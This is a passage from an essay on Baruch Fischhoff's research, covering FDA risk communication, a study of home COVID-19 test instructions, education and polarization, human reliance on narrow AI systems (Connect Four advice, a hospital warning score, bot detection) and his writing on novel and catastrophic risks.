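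In 2009, the FDA adopted a strategic plan for risk communication with more than 70 actions, some already under way. Two years later, it published *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, a guide by committee members and guests that Fischhoff edited with Noel Brewer and Julie Downs. The guide covers topics such as presenting numbers and interviewing audiences. It urges agencies to test every message before release, and its chapters explain how to do so with no budget, a small budget or a budget that matches the stakes.

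Fischhoff also recommended a division of labor in which subject-matter experts are responsible for the science, decision scientists work out which facts a choice depends on, psychologists decide how to express those facts, and communication specialists decide how to reach people. Ostrove, who described this in her interview, stressed that subject-matter experts should not decide what the public needs to know, because they do not know what it needs. She was unsure whether the FDA worked this way yet.

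Testing was difficult because research on the public needed approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which could take too long for an urgent warning. Ostrove's office therefore tried out messages informally on FDA employees. This was better than nothing, but employees are a poor stand-in for the public, and the mental models approach exists because insiders misjudge what outsiders know. Ostrove thought that by 2011, when she left, the agency took risk communication seriously but had too few social scientists. She is a well-informed witness but hardly an independent one, since her office managed the committee and she wrote a chapter of the guide.

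### Instructions for a home COVID-19 test

A decade after the guide, Fischhoff helped test instructions that the FDA had authorized. The study, *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results* (Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues, 2022), examined the Ellume kit, the first home COVID-19 test sold over the counter in the United States. Makers of such kits had to give the FDA evidence that the device worked, but not that people understood the instructions.

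A negative result is easy to misread because home tests miss many infections. How much it should reassure someone depends on how likely infection was beforehand. If a test never gives a false positive, then

$$\text{odds after a negative result} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - \text{sensitivity})$$

where sensitivity is the share of infections that the test detects. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of infection, or odds of 4 to 1, and takes a test with 70% sensitivity. A negative result lowers the odds to 1.2 to 1, which is still a 55% chance. The home tests were less sensitive than laboratory tests, whose sensitivity was itself only about 70%.

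In April 2021, the team recruited 360 American adults online and asked them to imagine being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who takes the test. Jamie had symptoms, a recent close contact with an infected person, both or neither. Participants saw the authorized instructions, a version the researchers had redesigned and tried out on potential users, or no instructions. The federal advice at the time was to quarantine despite a negative result in every case except the one with neither symptoms nor contact. After dropping 22 people who had rushed, the team analyzed 338 sets of answers. With a positive result, 95% chose quarantine whatever they had read. The differences appeared when the result was negative:

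| Instructions | Wrongly chose not to quarantine (three high-risk cases) | Same error, symptoms and contact | Quarantined needlessly (low-risk case) | Median estimate of infection, symptoms and contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 33% | 36% | 31% | 20% |
| Redesigned | 14% | 4% | 22% | 85% |
| None | 24% | 21% | 10% | 60% |

The redesigned instructions more than halved the dangerous error without making people more cautious generally. The authorized instructions apparently did worse than no instructions, though that difference could be due to chance. The groups were small, so in the case with both symptoms and contact, 36% and 4% represent ten people and one person out of 28. The overall difference between the two sets of instructions only just met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. The decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were younger and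 better educated than the public.

Woloshin and colleagues concluded that readers of the redesigned version understood the risks best. That conclusion is safer for the readers' decisions than for their probability estimates. With 70% sensitivity, an estimate of 85% after a negative result is right only if the chance before the test was about 95%, and Jamie's story does not include enough information to determine that chance.

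Readers could not tell which instructions were misleading. About four in five found each version easy to read, and 90% of those given the authorized text said it helped them know what to do after a negative result, compared with 91% of those given the redesigned text. Asking people whether a message is clear would have missed the problem, which is a strong argument for testing how they act on it.

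### Education and polarization

The girls and the test users had something to gain from accurate information, but information may not settle a public dispute. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) published evidence of this in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, which examined the "deficit model", the idea that people who reject scientific findings simply lack facts. If the model is correct, better-educated conservatives and liberals should be closer in their beliefs than less educated ones.

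They used data from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large, nationally representative survey of Americans, which asked about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. They compared the answers with people's political and religious identity and with three measures of education: highest qualification, whether the person had taken science at both school and college, and score on a science quiz.

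Conservatives were less likely than liberals to accept the scientific view on the first four topics. The political gap on these topics was significantly wider among better-educated people in 10 of 12 comparisons (four topics by three measures). Each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale lowered the odds of accepting evolution, and the drop was larger for people with more science education, whose odds multiplier per step was about 24% smaller. The pattern for religious identity was similar but less consistent. Education made no significant difference to the gap on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which had caused controversy without dividing Americans into the same camps. The climate result is the least certain because it rests on 141 people.

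Drummond and Fischhoff offered several explanations. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already believe, their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge, or they may be more aware of their side's position and so of what they are supposed to say. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations. Some of its questions were also poor, such as the one on evolution, which did not let people separate what scientists believe from their own beliefs.

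*Polarization for Controversial Scientific Issues Increases With More Education* (Rea, 2017), the university's announcement of the study, reported that beliefs "actually become increasingly polarized with education". The study compared different people rather than following the same people through school, so it cannot show that education causes polarization, and the researchers left that question open. They also found that people who trusted scientists more were more likely to accept scientists' conclusions, whatever their own politics or education.

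These results limit what can be expected of the mental models approach, but they do not contradict it. As the two researchers point out, a person can reject the Big Bang without practical consequences. Someone who misreads a COVID-19 test, however, may infect their family. Good information is more likely to work where being wrong has serious consequences and no group treats the answer as a sign of membership.

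### Two books from 2025

Fischhoff wrote *Risk: A Very Short Introduction* (2011) with John Kadvany for general readers. In 2025 he published two longer works, one about how universities should organize research and one about decisions.

In *Bounded disciplines and unbounded problems*, Fischhoff (2025) writes that scientists develop their expertise on problems narrow enough for one discipline to handle, while the problems people face in life are new, consequential and not confined to one discipline. He proposes reorganizing academic institutions, with schools of management as the model, so that researchers can excel in their own fields and also work with others on practical problems. Morgan remembers him saying that otherwise project leaders keep insisting it is too early for social science, until suddenly it is too late.

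The book grew out of lectures at Oxford in 2023. Saïd Business School's *Unbounded respect* (2023) summarizes one of them, which dealt with the two ways of misjudging people's competence. Overestimating it leaves people without help or protection they need, while underestimating it takes away decisions they could have made for themselves, as often happens to teenagers and medical patients. Fischhoff thinks experts are prone to underestimating people's competence because they judge others by knowledge that only specialists have.

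*Decisions: Studying and Supporting People Facing Hard Choices* applies the same concern to individual choices. It covers how people define their options and goals, judge their chances, weigh alternatives and cope with emotion, with examples from health care, energy and national security. Marcellus reports Fischhoff's view that people generally do fairly well in difficult circumstances, and that popular accounts often exaggerate their failings. He wants to equip people to choose without steering them toward a particular choice, partly by showing them the limits of expert judgment. In 1986, for example, he and Max Henrion found that physicists were overconfident about their measurements of physical constants.

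The COVID-19 trial gives his optimism some support. In the high-risk cases, three-quarters of the people given no instructions made the recommended choice, and the official text, if it had any effect, made people less likely to do so. Much of what looks like public incompetence may be the result of bad communication. But 14% still chose wrongly with instructions that specialists had written and tested for them, and his own hindsight experiments found an error that people could not correct even when told to. How well people do "in general" depends heavily on which decisions are counted, and nobody has a representative sample of people's decisions.

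## Studies of people using AI, and his writing on novel risks

Fischhoff did most of his studies of AI with his Carnegie Mellon colleague Alex Davis. In these studies, he asks whether people decide better with the information an AI system gives them than without it, which is much the same question he asked about warnings and test instructions. He tested narrow systems that play a game, rate hospital patients or spot fake accounts, not general-purpose language models.

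### Advice in a game of Connect Four

In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) had participants play 10 games of Connect Four, in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid and the first to line up four wins. At each turn, participants proposed a move, saw an AI agent's recommendations and then made their actual move, so the researchers could see when the advice changed a participant's mind.

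The agents were neural networks with a low, medium or high amount of training. Their recommendations appeared as either categories or probabilities, and each participant experienced only one of the six combinations.

People with the highly skilled agent played better, but their improvement soon stopped because they followed it uncritically. People with weaker agents relied on them too little. The display format made no difference to how well people played or what they chose.

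A simpler case shows what the right amount of reliance would be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability $p$, an adviser is right with probability $q$, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+p(1-q)}$$

If the person is right 60% of the time and the adviser 80%, the adviser is right in 73% of their disagreements. If the adviser is right only 55% of the time, that figure falls to 45%, so the person should usually keep their own answer but switch when unusually unsure. Always following a much better adviser is therefore not foolish. However, a person who does so can never outperform the adviser, which may be why the players stopped improving.

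Other researchers have also found that people use advice imperfectly. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people reversed about 30% of the choices that another person or an algorithm contradicted. They did so more often when their first choice was wrong, so they had some sense of when they needed help. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a test in which the AI's advice appeared only when it contradicted the participant. People kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, but gave up their wrong answer only 59% of the time when it was right. Their overall performance was not significantly different from that of people who got advice in other ways.

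In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams on a harder task, assessing whether quantitative social science studies are reproducible. Teams of researchers did no better with an AI assistant than without one, and they did worse when the AI was in charge. This ranking may change, since the teams used models older than today's.

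### Interns and an early-warning system

Fischhoff and Davis had earlier worked with a group of physicians on a test in a real hospital. In *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019) compared interns (first-year doctors in training) with the Rothman Index. This commercial program uses vital signs, laboratory results, heart monitoring and nurses' assessments to rate how sick patients are.

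Once or twice a week between July and December 2015, the researchers asked interns at a 792-bed teaching hospital to estimate the percent chance that each of their patients would deteriorate within 24 hours. Deterioration meant that staff would call the rapid response team or unexpectedly move the patient to intensive care. The researchers recorded the program's rating at the same time. Interns could have looked it up, but an informal poll suggested that the medical teams did not.

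The study covered 1,874 patient-days (one patient on one day), and patients deteriorated on 35 of them, or 1.9%. The team scored the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program scored 0.73 and the interns 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

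If anything, the comparison favored the program. The interns were treating these patients, so whenever they prevented a deterioration they had predicted, their prediction looked wrong. The team also lost detail by reducing the interns' percentages to three levels of risk to match the program's output. And it combined the program's color codes and warning flags in the way that made the program most accurate.

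The interns and the program often worried about different patients:

| Who rated the patient high risk | Patient-days | Deteriorations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 61 | 7 | 11.5% |
| Interns only | 161 | 6 | 3.7% |
| Program only | 174 | 7 | 4.0% |
| Neither | 1,478 | 15 | 1.0% |

A statistical model that combined the two ratings did better than either alone. It scored 0.75 according to the article's abstract and 0.78 according to its results section. Its improvement over the program was borderline statistically significant. The team also appears to have tested the model on the same 35 deteriorations it was fitted to, which tends to inflate a model's score.

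Later evidence suggests that the program was not a strong representative of AI. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three proprietary AI scores, including the Rothman Index, with three simple public scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. According to Inside Precision Medicine, only one of the AI scores, eCART, predicted deterioration better than NEWS, a simple score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. (Churpek had helped to develop a forerunner of eCART.)

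### Skill and suspicion

A hospital might respond to the interns' study by watching every patient whom either the interns or the program rated high risk. It would catch 20 of the 35 deteriorations, compared with 13 for the interns alone and 14 for the program alone. But this would take 396 patient-days of watching instead of 222 or 235, and the interns or the program alone could also catch more deteriorations by rating more patients high risk.

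Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate, $H$, is how often someone raises the alarm when there is something to find, and the false alarm rate, $F$, is how often they raise it when there is not. The function $z$ converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$, are then

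$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A $d'$ of zero means guessing. A higher $c$ means that the person needs more evidence before raising the alarm.

The interns' high-risk ratings had a hit rate of 37% and a false alarm rate of 11%, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.9, about the same as the program's. Watching everyone on either list raises $d'$ only to 1.0 but lowers $c$ from over 0.7 to 0.3. A single rater with a $d'$ of 0.9 and as many false alarms as the combined list would catch about 53% of deteriorations, compared with the combined list's 57%. Most of the gain in deteriorations caught therefore comes from raising the alarm more often.

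*Duped by Bots* (Kenny, Fischhoff, Davis and two others, 2022) applied the theory to social bots, automated accounts that pass for people on social media. In September 2020, 113 Americans recruited online judged whether each of 50 real Twitter profiles belonged to a human or a bot. No one knew the true answers for certain, so the researchers used the probabilities from two bot-detection programs that largely agreed about these profiles. By that standard, half were probably bots.

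The participants' sensitivity was about 0.4. Someone with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would be right 58% of the time. But the participants strongly favored "human", and had about a 76% chance of giving that answer for a typical profile.

This leaning could mean that participants thought it worse to insult a person than to be fooled by a bot, or that they expected most accounts to be human. That expectation was correct outside the experiment, since estimates at the time put bots at 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts. If one account in ten is a bot, someone with a sensitivity of 0.4 will make the fewest mistakes by calling every account human. The low sensitivity is therefore more worrying than the leaning, because making people more suspicious would mostly lead them to accuse more humans of being bots.

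Participants were more likely to call a profile a bot when its politics opposed their own. Those who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from humans, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that frequent users may come to believe they can spot bots because they never find out when they are wrong. The result comes from one small sample, and the bots were made before language models could write fluent, distinct posts for every fake account.

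### Experts without feedback

Fischhoff thinks that experts face a similar problem when a technology is new. In *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* (Scientific American, 2019), he explained that risk analysts break a complex danger into parts they know more about. For a self-driving car, the parts might include the chances that its laser sensors detect a pedestrian, that the pedestrian behaves predictably, and that a driver takes over in time when either of those things doesn't happen. Scientists understood the physics of the sensors well, but not how the sensors perform in snow and gloom. Hardly anyone had studied how pedestrians behave around such cars, and studies of drivers predicted that they could not stay alert enough for rare emergencies.

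When scientific evidence is lacking, analysts rely on expert judgment. Fischhoff thinks such judgment is often quite good, but only if the experts get good feedback. Weather forecasters can compare each forecast with the rain gauge at their station, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Experts on self-driving cars or gene editing had no such record, so they could not know how accurate their estimates were. Driverless taxis have since carried many passengers, so some of that feedback now exists for cars.

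People can misunderstand even a well-calibrated forecast. Some take a 70% chance of rain to mean rain for 70% of the time or over 70% of the area, when it means a 70% chance of at least 0.01 inch at the station. Fischhoff had been interested in this confusion for decades, and his vita lists a 1980 paper, written with Lichtenstein and two others, on how people misinterpret rain forecasts. Words are usually less clear than numbers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts signed an estimate that described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility", but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80%.

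Experts are often overconfident when they forecast a technology's future cost and performance, so the true value falls outside their predicted range too often. In 2021 Fischhoff and several colleagues proposed a partial remedy: going back and forth between technical specialists and people who know about policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on political, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who got no help.

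Widening the ranges moved them in the right direction if they were originally too narrow, as the record suggests. But a forecaster can always widen a range, and a very wide one is useless for planning. Until the actual costs and performance are known, we can't tell whether the briefings made the forecasts better or just more cautious.

### Catastrophes of unknown probability

People may never get useful feedback about some dangers, because the first case would be a disaster. Fischhoff discussed such dangers in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), a review of *Catastrophe* by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Posner's examples included asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, pandemics started by terrorists and runaway reactions in physics experiments. Posner argued that such risks are larger and more numerous than people suppose, and that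 people neglect them because they struggle to take seriously events that have no historical record.

Fischhoff agreed with Posner that people tend to look at decisions one at a time and so miss how small risks add up. His example was driving. About one trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. The two figures are consistent if a person makes some 50,000 trips in a lifetime, or about two a day for 70 years. Posner wanted society to take the same cumulative view of many improbable catastrophes.

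Fischhoff thought the weakest point was "intrinsic" to Posner's argument. He asked how anyone could know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are. He felt Posner moved too quickly from this question to the easier one of how much to spend once a threat is known to be real. He still thought economics could help frame the choices, such as whether to discount future lives as economists discount future income.

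The objection is a good argument against ranking catastrophes confidently, but it does not justify ignoring them. A risk of unknown size may be large, and Fischhoff did not find the lack of knowledge reassuring. In the Scientific American article, he recalled that in 1979 he joined a Department of Energy project on climate change, which concluded that "the probable outcome is beyond human experience". He thought the evidence was already strong enough then to show that the world was taking an enormous gamble.

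Fischhoff was least comfortable with Posner's use of psychology, which often did not match his own reading of the research and gave similar weight to sources of very different quality. For people from outside the field, he ranked evidence from strongest to weakest: meta-analyses of all the research on a topic, reviews by scientists, individual empirical results, essays by nonscientists, and partisan polemics.

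### The Moral Machine

Fischhoff also stressed in *Scientific American* that people who agree about the size of a risk may still disagree about what to do. A well-known example is whom a self-driving car should spare if it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes a website that put such dilemmas to the public. Visitors judged 13 scenarios in a session, each with two possible outcomes, such as killing the passenger or killing several pedestrians. The site went viral and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

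Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) responded to the survey in a letter to Nature titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The survey's creators later defended it against critics in general. They agreed that policy experts should settle the ethical trade-offs rather than a referendum, but argued that experts need to know what the public prefers, if only to prepare for the reaction when they decide otherwise. German experts, for example, had ruled out any discrimination by age, while most participants favored sparing children over the elderly.

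This role for the survey is modest enough that the two sides may not disagree much. Fischhoff could hardly object to asking the public, since he had done it himself in Eugene. But *Acceptable Risk* had argued that people accept or reject whole options, and the Moral Machine deliberately left out the option most people would want, having the car slow down and stop safely. Its 40 million answers are good evidence of how website visitors resolve a forced choice, but much weaker evidence of what rules the public would accept for real cars.
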